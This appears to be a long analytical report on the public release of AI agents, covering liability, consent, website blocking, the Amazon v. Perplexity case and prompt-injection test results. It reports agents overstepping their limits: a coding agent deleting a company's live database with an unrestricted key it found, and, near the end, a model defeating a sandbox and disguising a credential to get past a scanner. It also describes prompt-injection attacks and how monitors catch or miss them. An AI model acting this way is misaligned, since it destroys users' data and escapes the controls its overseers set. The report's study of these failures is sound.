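Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

Anthropic first wrote that the attackers' agent had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. According to Anthropic's full report, the agent also claimed to have login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic did not quantify the damage and could see only what happened on its own service. It has an interest both in looking vigilant and in its product not looking dangerous, so it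 is hard to guess which way its account might be biased.

In October 2024, Anthropic reasoned that a would-be hacker who needed a model to operate the mouse was probably not an extreme threat. This held up in a narrow sense, since these attackers were well-resourced professionals and their main tool was a coding agent. But the campaign showed that an agent could do the work of a large team for people who already had the expertise. It also came only about eleven months after Anthropic launched computer use. The gap may have been even shorter, because in June 2025 Anthropic had found an earlier set of intrusions in which people used AI but directed it more closely.

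Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that attackers can use like this. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. That may be a good reason to release a strong agent, but unlike Anthropic's argument for computer use, it does not depend on the stakes being low.

### Deleted data

Agents have also done serious damage without any attacker. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion affected rental firms and drivers who had not chosen to use the agent. Jer Crane, the founder, said some firms could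 not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

The agent ran into a problem with login details during a routine task. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it found an access key stored elsewhere and used it to delete the data without asking for confirmation. The key carried no restrictions. PocketOS restored a partial backup with large gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that three months of reservations had vanished but that the company recovered its data two days later.

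Most of this comes from Crane, who had contacted lawyers and blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly. The news coverage also emphasized an apology the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. The apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can write a fluent account of its reasons whether or not it is true.

Deleting a database takes one command. A much weaker agent with the same key could have done the same damage, so the loss reflected the agent's access at least as much as its ability. People give more access to agents that usually do good work, but a model's weakness alone was never enough to limit the damage from its mistakes. Anthropic seems to have understood this in 2024, when it advised developers to run computer use on an isolated machine with few privileges.

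Other reports fit the same pattern, but on thinner evidence. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counted 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker present. However, Cyera is a security company that sells protection against such losses, and its count can't be converted to an accident rate without knowing how many tasks agents performed.

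The best available data on agent actions overall is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions.

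These figures are reassuring, as Anthropic said, but it also warned that averages can hide dangerous cases. PocketOS lost its database to a single tool call, which would barely affect the averages in a sample of a million. The riskier groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories, though Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules stopped the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. An irreversible action is not necessarily a mistake, so the 0.8% cannot be compared with Operator's 0.5%.

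The same study also shows how often users skip the confirmations that could catch errors. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interpreted as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching may work well for a long coding task, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

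### More users, and agents that still often fail

Agent use has grown greatly since Operator's launch. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a more general agent, together had over 35 million, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese news site Sina. Part of the rise comes from counting a second product.

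In December OpenAI extended its "dots", agents that stay on all the time and act without prompting, to the $20-a-month plan. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT in some form, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), although many may never use an agent. Dots can sign in to websites and pay for things with the user's permission, but the user has to confirm every payment.

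If 35 million weekly users each set an agent one task a week, agents would do 5 million tasks a day. At Operator's serious error rate of 0.5%, they would make 25,000 serious errors a day. This is not an estimate for 2026, because Operator is a different and much older agent. Weekly users rose about sevenfold between June and September, so if each user set as many tasks as before, the rate of serious errors would have had to fall by about 86% to keep the total from rising.

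Agents have improved, but they still fail at many everyday tasks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on the same 77 live-web tasks, such as planning trips and choosing products. A run passed if its overall score reached 85% and no part scored below 3 out of 5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks, and only 32% of all runs passed. GPT-6 Sol passed about 30% of tasks at its low effort setting and 45% at its highest, so people who choose a quicker or cheaper setting may get a noticeably worse agent.

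Most of these failures would not hurt anyone. Even the best agents commonly claimed more than the page they cited supported, which leaves the user with a poor recommendation but does not delete their data. Some tests are also very hard. In *CAP* (2026), where each task spanned 2 to 14 websites, the best browser agent fully completed 8% of tasks and people completed 10%.

Agents do worst at the tasks where a mistake costs money. The best agent completed 33% of everyday online tasks in a test that checked the details an agent was about to submit, such as the date and class of a flight, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. Decodo, which sells web-data services, rated 45 agents on ten abilities, and they averaged 0.43 out of 2 on transactions. Many reached the checkout but could not finish the purchase. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* also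 reported Decodo's finding that more than half of the agents able to handle multi-step work had no documented safeguard before irreversible actions, though some may have undocumented ones.

An agent that stops at the checkout cannot buy the wrong thing, so this kind of unreliability protects users a little. If an agent completes 20% of purchases and gets 10% of those wrong, 2 in every 100 attempts end in a wrong purchase. If it improves to completing 90% and getting 5% of those wrong, 4.5 in every 100 do. The improved agent is far more useful and its error rate on completed purchases is half as high, but each attempt is more than twice as likely to end in a wrong purchase.

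### How long the stakes stayed low

The worst single outcome from the first computer-using agents was probably as limited as their makers thought. By September 2025, that was no longer true of commercial agents in general. A supporter could rightly object that Anthropic's safety levels are about catastrophes and that a handful of intrusions is not one. But the argument for early release depends on mistakes and misuse doing little harm, and the theft of data from large companies and government agencies is not a small harm.

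Total harm was low at launch mostly because few people had access, which supports a limited trial more than a wide release. It is unknown whether harm stayed low. Finding out would require companies to publish how many tasks their agents carry out and what share go seriously wrong despite the safeguards, and someone to measure how often people make the same mistakes without an agent.

None of the accidents above struck everyone at once, although the PocketOS deletion was a small version of such a failure, since one lost database disrupted many rental firms. The lack of a mass failure so far is only modestly reassuring, because even if a shared fault struck once every 200 days on average, about one year in six would pass without one.

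## Who bears the risk when an unfinished agent is released to the public?

When an AI agent deleted the PocketOS database, drivers lost their bookings even though they hadn't benefited from the agent. Adding up the harm that an early release causes and prevents doesn't show who suffers, so a release could reduce total harm and still be unfair to the people it hurts.

The company gets most of the lessons, along with revenue and customers, and users get convenience. People who never chose the agent share the danger. In return, they get a safer agent later if the company learns something and acts on it.

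| | What they can gain | What they can lose | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Lessons, revenue, customers | Reputation, lawsuits | Yes, it decides on the release |
| Users | Time and effort | Money, data, accounts | Yes, and they can stop |
| People users write to, or whose details are on the screen | Very little | Privacy, time | Rarely, since they may not know |
| Site owners | Some extra sales | Advertising, security, control over access | Only if they can recognise the agent |
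| Software maintainers | Some useful fixes | Time, the safety of their software | Only by ignoring or blocking it |
| The public | Safer agents later, perhaps | Fraud, disrupted services | Only through governments |

Who bears the harm also affects how much harm there is. In the earlier worked example, expanding a limited trial to a wide release avoided another 5 units of later harm but caused another 13. Suppose the company values the lessons in full, because it will use them in its products, but bears only a fifth of the extra harm, through lost customers and lawsuits. It weighs a benefit of 5 against a harm of 2.6 and chooses the wide release, which leaves everyone together 8 units worse off. It would choose the trial only if it bore more than 5/13, or about 38%, of the extra harm. The numbers are invented, but any company that can leave others to bear the harm from its mistakes has an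 incentive to release too widely.

### What users agree to

In October 2024 Anthropic told people trying its computer-use beta to take "relevant precautions". Most of them were developers, who could at least look up how to isolate the agent on a separate machine. Anthropic now offers computer use to individual subscribers on their own computers, still as a beta. On the help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it warns them that no sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) separates Claude from their applications. It recommends keeping Claude away from banking, healthcare and government apps, and strongly advises against using the feature for contracts, medical information or apps that contain other people's personal information.

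Anthropic's warnings are candid by the standards of consumer software. The company also blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, asks before Claude opens each new app, and lets users stop Claude at any point. It warns that training Claude to avoid risky operations does not guarantee that it will. But its advice is hard to follow, because the warning about other people's information, taken literally, rules out nearly every email program, calendar and customer list. Claude can avoid some of this problem by reaching services such as Gmail through direct connections instead of the screen. Even a careful user may be caught off guard, since Claude can click a link in an approved email app and open a browser that the user never approved.

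To agree to a risk, people need some idea of how likely it is. Anthropic lists dangers on the page without estimating how often they occur, so a reader cannot tell whether one task in ten or one in ten thousand goes badly wrong. OpenAI published error counts for Operator, but in a technical report that few ordinary users would read.

Experience with the agent doesn't help much either. If one task in 200 goes seriously wrong, someone who has set 50 tasks has about a 78% chance of having seen no serious errors. That person will reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable and give it more to do. Prompt injection is even harder to judge, because it depends on what strangers have put on pages that the user may never look at. The agent also changes, and people who signed up for Operator in January 2025 were using a different model by May.

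Users also have to trust that the settings work. International Business Times UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* described a proposed class action against Perplexity, the AI search company that makes the Comet browser. The plaintiffs allege that Comet kept sending the company the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. They filed the suit on 27 November 2026, and no court has ruled on it.

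Anthropic offers this version of computer use to individuals but not on its business plans, Team and Enterprise, so the customers most likely to have a security department cannot use it. Adults can take risks with their own property, and Anthropic tells users that it is sharing the feature early because it "gets better with real usage". That seems to be enough for a user to consent to the agent organising a folder. The user's consent is much weaker when the agent has access to an inbox, and it cannot cover the people who wrote the emails.

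### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Like most consumer software terms, AI companies' consumer terms usually disclaim any promise that the product will work and cap what the company owes, often at roughly what the customer has paid. Courts do not always enforce these clauses, but a user who loses a large sum through an agent's mistake cannot count on the company to repay it.

The user could not count on the bank either. JPMorgan's chief financial officer said that customers who share their logins with agents could be responsible for what follows (Parvez, 2026, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said of people who use agents that "they should understand the risk" (quoted in ABC Money, 2026, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*). The law is less settled than these remarks suggest. A customer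 who lets an agent read an account has not obviously agreed to a transfer, and responsibility would depend on the contracts, the circumstances and the applicable law, as International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* noted.

Meta has offered something closer to compensation. Its personal agent Muse, which can shop and fill in forms, launched in September 2026 with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. This resembles the purchase protection on a credit card, which pays the shopper, and would do little to help a stranger whose details the agent sent to the wrong address.

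There is a good case for making the company pay for losses. It can fix a fault for every user at once, spread the cost across all its customers, and decide how widely to release the agent. But users decide how much access to grant, and they would have less reason to be careful if the company covered every loss. The company might also respond by selling agents only to large businesses.

One compromise would hold users responsible for what they asked an agent to do and companies responsible for anything it did beyond that. This would require a record of what the user allowed. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the finance software company Embat, proposed one in comments that ABC Money reported. He pointed out that businesses already let other people act on their accounts through mandates, which set limits, require second approvals and record who authorised what. An agent could carry a digital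 mandate instead of the customer's password. This would settle arguments about instructions, but a bank still would not know whether the customer understood the mandate when signing it.

### Websites that refuse agents

Site owners never agreed to take part in previews of AI agents, and many have tried to opt out. Amazon was among the first. In August 2025, Digiday reported that Amazon was blocking outside AI companies, while Walmart and eBay had made no such changes to their sites. That November, Amazon said in a statement reported in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to participate.

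When Meta launched Muse, Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords.

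JPMorgan said in October that it was stopping outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab also restrict them, according to International Business Times UK. Schwab's chief executive said it turns away "tens and twenties" of attempts a week, a small number for a large broker. Axios had reported that some agents contacted bank call centres and some appeared to go beyond their users' instructions, but Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

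Other businesses set conditions. Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay to license its data. Citigroup lets approved services read account information but not move money, and Schwab is building a similar connection. Delta's website stopped agents from booking tickets, though the airline did not confirm to Parvez that the block was deliberate. Some blocks are probably accidental, because an agent clicking quickly through a site looks much like a fraudster's program. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, has instead opened its storefronts to agents.

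Website owners who want to refuse AI agents can do little if they cannot tell which visitors are agents. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, appears to websites as a person using Chrome, so a site that tries to block such agents may block real customers too. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, expects ordinary supermarket websites to start making shoppers solve puzzles to prove that they are human. If he is right, people who have never used an agent will lose time so that others can have the convenience of using one.

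Site owners have commercial reasons to block agents. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, and agents don't browse sponsored products as human shoppers do. Amazon has also tested its own agent that buys from other companies' websites. Banks may worry that agents will help customers move their deposits. The blocks are therefore weak evidence that agents are dangerous, but good evidence that many site owners do not consent to them.

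### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have begun to decide whether a site owner's refusal to admit AI agents has legal force. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label its agent so that Amazon could recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

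In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. She found that the agent entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", so the customer's consent alone was not enough. According to a summary of the case by the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), the courts suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect.

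The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw the order out on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains its reasoning. The law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, and the user's machine then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken this law. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court describing the agent as "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

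The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned whether the agent might pick a poor product or price. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court said a ban would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". That reasoning resembles the argument for early release, but the court was deciding a narrow question about hacking. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence).

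The decision may also protect some agents better than others. It depended on Perplexity's servers not communicating directly with Amazon's, and Cooley warned that agents that do not go through the user's computer face greater legal risk. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's machines, and Muse runs on a virtual machine that Meta provides, so neither company could simply rely on Perplexity's victory.

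The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December a federal judge cut parts of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet reached a final decision on the merits.

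Perplexity's win may not be good news for its users, because the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with them. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. He did not want websites to trap people with terms that nobody reads, but he also saw why the law might respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's. For now, users carry a lot of responsibility, because they accessed the site, shared the password with the agent and accepted the terms of the company that made it.

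### Outsiders reached by agents under test

An agent that has not been released to the public can still affect outsiders. In 2026, during a test that was not part of a public preview, an OpenAI agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the Australian government about it. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent pressured a real person who maintained a piece of software.

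Supporters of early release can fairly cite these cases. Private testing, which critics often describe as the safe alternative to a public release, here affected a government service and a stranger. The Institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. But both cases also weaken the idea that a company can limit an agent's risks to people who have agreed to them. Users of a public preview at least know they are using an agent, whereas a maintainer who receives a message or an official who runs a portal depends on the tester to notice what happened and say so promptly.

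### The comparison with research on human subjects

A company that releases an unfinished agent partly to find out what goes wrong is running something like an experiment on people. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, public health officials left hundreds of Black men untreated and misled them about their illness. A government commission later wrote the Belmont Report of 1979, which strongly influenced American research ethics. One of its principles, justice, concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens.

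Federal rules turn such principles into requirements. Researchers must explain the foreseeable risks, an independent board must approve the study, and participants can leave at any time. If the study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must say whether they will compensate people who are injured. They cannot use a consent form to make participants give up their legal rights.

Agent previews do poorly on most of these. Companies warn users about risks without saying how likely they are, and they give outsiders no warning at all. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack Operator, but no independent board could have refused the launch. The companies' terms limit what an injured user can claim, which is nearly the opposite of the research rule. Users can stop using an agent, but someone whose private details it has sent to a stranger cannot take them back.

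Defenders of early release reply that this objection would apply to nearly every new product. A beta version of an email program can also send a message to the wrong person, and companies release those without an ethics review. People often impose small risks on strangers without asking, and the law mostly deals with this by requiring reasonable care and letting injured people sue. If every outsider had to consent, any one of them could block any product.

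The law also separates research that aims at general knowledge from a company's efforts to improve its products. That distinction does not always satisfy people. In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell reported that they had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to learn whether emotions spread between them. The journal that published the study acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules, but expressed concern about consent and the lack of a chance to opt out.

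The reply is a good answer to the demand that everybody consent, but the comparison with ordinary betas fails in two ways. First, when a photo editor crashes, the person who chose to test it loses the work. An agent sends, buys and changes things, often under the user's name, so more of its mistakes affect other people. They may not know that an unfinished program was involved, which makes it hard to avoid the program or sue its maker. Second, Anthropic and OpenAI gave learning from weak agents as a reason to release them, while the makers of photo editors do not usually say that the public should put up with mistakes now because later versions could be dangerous. If the companies learn partly from outsiders' losses, they owe those outsiders more than the maker of a photo editor would.

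Research ethics mostly protects participants. American review boards weigh the risks to subjects, but the rules barely cover bystanders. In some studies of possible HIV cures, volunteers stop taking their medication, which can put their sexual partners at risk, and ethicists still disagree about what researchers owe those partners. Applying these rules to AI agents would therefore most protect users, who have already had some choice about taking the risk.

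A better model may be the American rules for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. The rules set strict conditions, including that researchers consult the community and announce the study publicly beforehand, and that they inform the patient or family as soon as they can. The comparison is imperfect, because those patients stand to benefit from the treatment, while a stranger gets little from someone else's shopping agent. But an agent's maker could similarly protect outsiders who cannot consent in advance by making the agent identify itself, publishing what it may do, telling outsiders quickly when it affects them, and paying for the damage.

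The companies could identify their agents with little engineering work, but doing so might hurt their users considerably, because Amazon could use the identification to block an agent that finds lower prices elsewhere. That is partly why civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposed Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law. A bank has a stronger case for refusing agents than a shop does, because a mistaken transfer can empty an account, while a mistaken purchase can usually be returned.

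## What did early release teach, and could it have been learned another way?

Strangers bear some of an agent's risk and are supposed to get safer agents in return. Whether they do depends on what companies learn from real use. A lesson supports public release only if the company could not have learned it from tests or from a small group of willing users, and it supports releasing agents while they are weak only if it still applies to strong ones.

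Prompt injection is the best lesson to check because both companies expected it to be a serious problem, outsiders have had about two years to attack their agents, and the companies have published figures during that time.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI collected 31 prompt injections, each of which had worked on some earlier version of its model. With no safeguards, 62% of them worked. Better prompting alone cut this to 47%. On the finished model, which OpenAI had also made more resistant, 23% worked, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI reviewed those remaining cases by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

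OpenAI also built a monitor, a separate program that watches the screen and pauses the agent when the program detects a possible injection. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks drawn from sessions with red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

OpenAI learned before releasing Operator to the public that the model would sometimes follow instructions in on-screen text, that prompting alone would not stop this, and that a monitor could catch many of the remaining cases.

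A red team could not learn how often real attackers would try, because it decides for itself how many attacks to make. That rate matters a great deal for a monitor because it affects how many of the warnings are real. This monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million screens, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,400 false alarms, so only about one warning in 35 would be real. Users who see mostly false alarms will learn to dismiss the warnings. If one screen in 100 contained an attack, three warnings in four would be real.

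### From a pilot to general release

Anthropic was more cautious with its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, than it had been with computer use. In August 2025 it offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers and asked for volunteers whose work was not sensitive. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* argues that internal testing can't reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit, or how malicious content appears in practice.

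The company had already tested 123 attacks, and 23.6% succeeded when the extension had no safeguards. In one attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. New safeguards cut the overall rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". He doubted it was ever a good idea to release such an agent without completely reliable protection.

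By November, Anthropic was testing the extension with an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques known to work. The attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 10.7% of the time with the pilot's original safeguards and 2.0% of the time with the improved ones. Since the model was the same, the improvement came from the safeguards. The attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan that month and to its other paid plans in December.

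It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the pilot. Anthropic had said it would use real examples from the pilot to train its models and classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text). But in November it described training Claude on simulated web pages, improving the classifiers and having human experts attack the agent. It could have done most of that without customers, though examples from the pilot may have improved the classifiers.

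In 2026 Anthropic made the extension generally available and published results from a harder test. It had retired its first test because its newest models resisted every attack in it, even without extra safeguards. The new test used stronger attacks devised by professional red teams. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 16.7% of the new attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded when the model had the best safeguards of November 2025. The figure Anthropic published that November was 1.4%.

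On the November test, the safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of more than 80%. On the new test, they cut it from 17.6% to 16.7%, or about 5%. The two tests also differed in their settings and grading, but a gap this large suggests that the safeguards worked mainly against attacks people already knew about. Anyone who used the extension that winter was less protected against a skilled attacker than the published 1.4% implied.

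Later models did much better on the new test. Extra safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero. With safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic said these were all in low-severity scenarios.

### Which figures can be compared

Plotting all these rates on one chart and drawing a line down to zero would be misleading, for the reasons shown in the table below.

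| Date | Agent or model | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | 31 attacks that had fooled earlier versions | 62% | 23% |
| August 2025 | Claude in Chrome | 123 attacks | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based agent, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
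| 2026, general release | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks by professional red teams | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, general release | Claude Opus 5 | Same as above | 3.8% | 0% |

Comparisons are fair within a row and between the last two rows. Other comparisons mostly reflect differences between the tests. The figures for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card, look very bad because they count an attack as successful if any of up to 200 attempts worked. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted every attack.

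Nor can anyone convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt were an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts more than 99% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

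The actual rate was 63%. Attacks apparently fail in some situations almost no matter how often they are tried, but succeed quickly in others. An average doesn't show this difference, and an attacker who can try repeatedly will look for the weak situations.

Published hijacking rates for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, differ widely. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards took effect. On a help page, Anthropic put the rate at under 0.08% with current safeguards, in a test that combined known techniques. Both figures may be accurate, but customers would judge the risk very differently depending on which one they saw.

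Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published only one prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, covering attacks through connected services, and that Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's figures look bad partly because it publishes more of them.

### Do the companies think they can solve it?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. It still expected to reduce the risk by finding attacks early and responding quickly, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker built for this purpose and trained by trial and error, which the company said was finding weaknesses in its Atlas browser before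 criminals could use them. A company can run this kind of attacker without releasing anything.

Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025 and a "moving target" in 2026, after attack success rates on its own models had fallen close to zero. The Decoder was more optimistic in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which noted that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, zero successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The results for Opus 4.5 also show how quickly a very low rate can rise when the attacks change.

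The latest results are good, with exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that, without extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested and was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims that the company's attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor sells AI security services and so has an interest in that finding.

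Over two years of work on prompt injection, lessons about particular attacks went out of date quickly, while the general design lasted much longer. It trains the model to resist, has a separate program check what the model reads, and checks or confirms the model's actions. OpenAI kept this layered approach when it put a stronger model into Operator in May 2025. But OpenAI had worked out the design before Operator had any customers, so its durability is better evidence for the value of testing than for the value of release.

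### What outsiders found

Public release does let people whom companies did not choose test the agents. After OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a link could manipulate its agent. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, instructions injected into one page could make the agent read data from a different website. Browsers have mostly prevented websites from reading each other's data since 1995.

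The firm Forever Security later found flaws in the browsers built into five AI coding assistants, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Each company had loosened the usual browser rules so that the AI could preview projects or read pages. A company could attack its own model for months without finding these flaws, because they are in the software around the model.

This is the best evidence on prompt injection in favour of release. Researchers with no contract can test whatever they like and publish what they find. But they need a copy of the product, and they can test it without millions of other people using it. Companies could give many independent researchers early access, on terms that let them publish.

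Finding a flaw is also useful only if the company fixes it. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Codex and Microsoft's VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Forever had not heard from OpenAI since reporting the problem in July. Anthropic and Microsoft turned down its reports because users must first say they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the assistants are unusable without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic turned down Forever's report but then accepted one that another firm had filed a day later.

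His point is about users, and companies do learn a lot about them from real use. A paid tester who uses an agent for an afternoon will read the warnings, but someone who has used it for a year may not. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users do. This lesson should also apply to stronger agents, because people's habits don't change when the model does. But a company could learn it from a few hundred people over several months.

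Real criminals and spies are harder to replace. Anthropic learned from the 2025 espionage campaign how a well-resourced group would organise an attack around its agent, which no volunteer would have shown it. A small pilot is unlikely to attract such a group. But the attackers had already broken into several organisations by the time Anthropic learned how they worked.

### OpenAI's long-running model

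The most detailed account of a company learning from use is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It describes what went wrong in an internal release that spring, when OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. A sandbox blocked this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then posted the results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records in the competition built on it.

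In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, it disguised a login credential to get past the scanner and said openly that it was doing so. Each step could look harmless on its own, and OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this behaviour.

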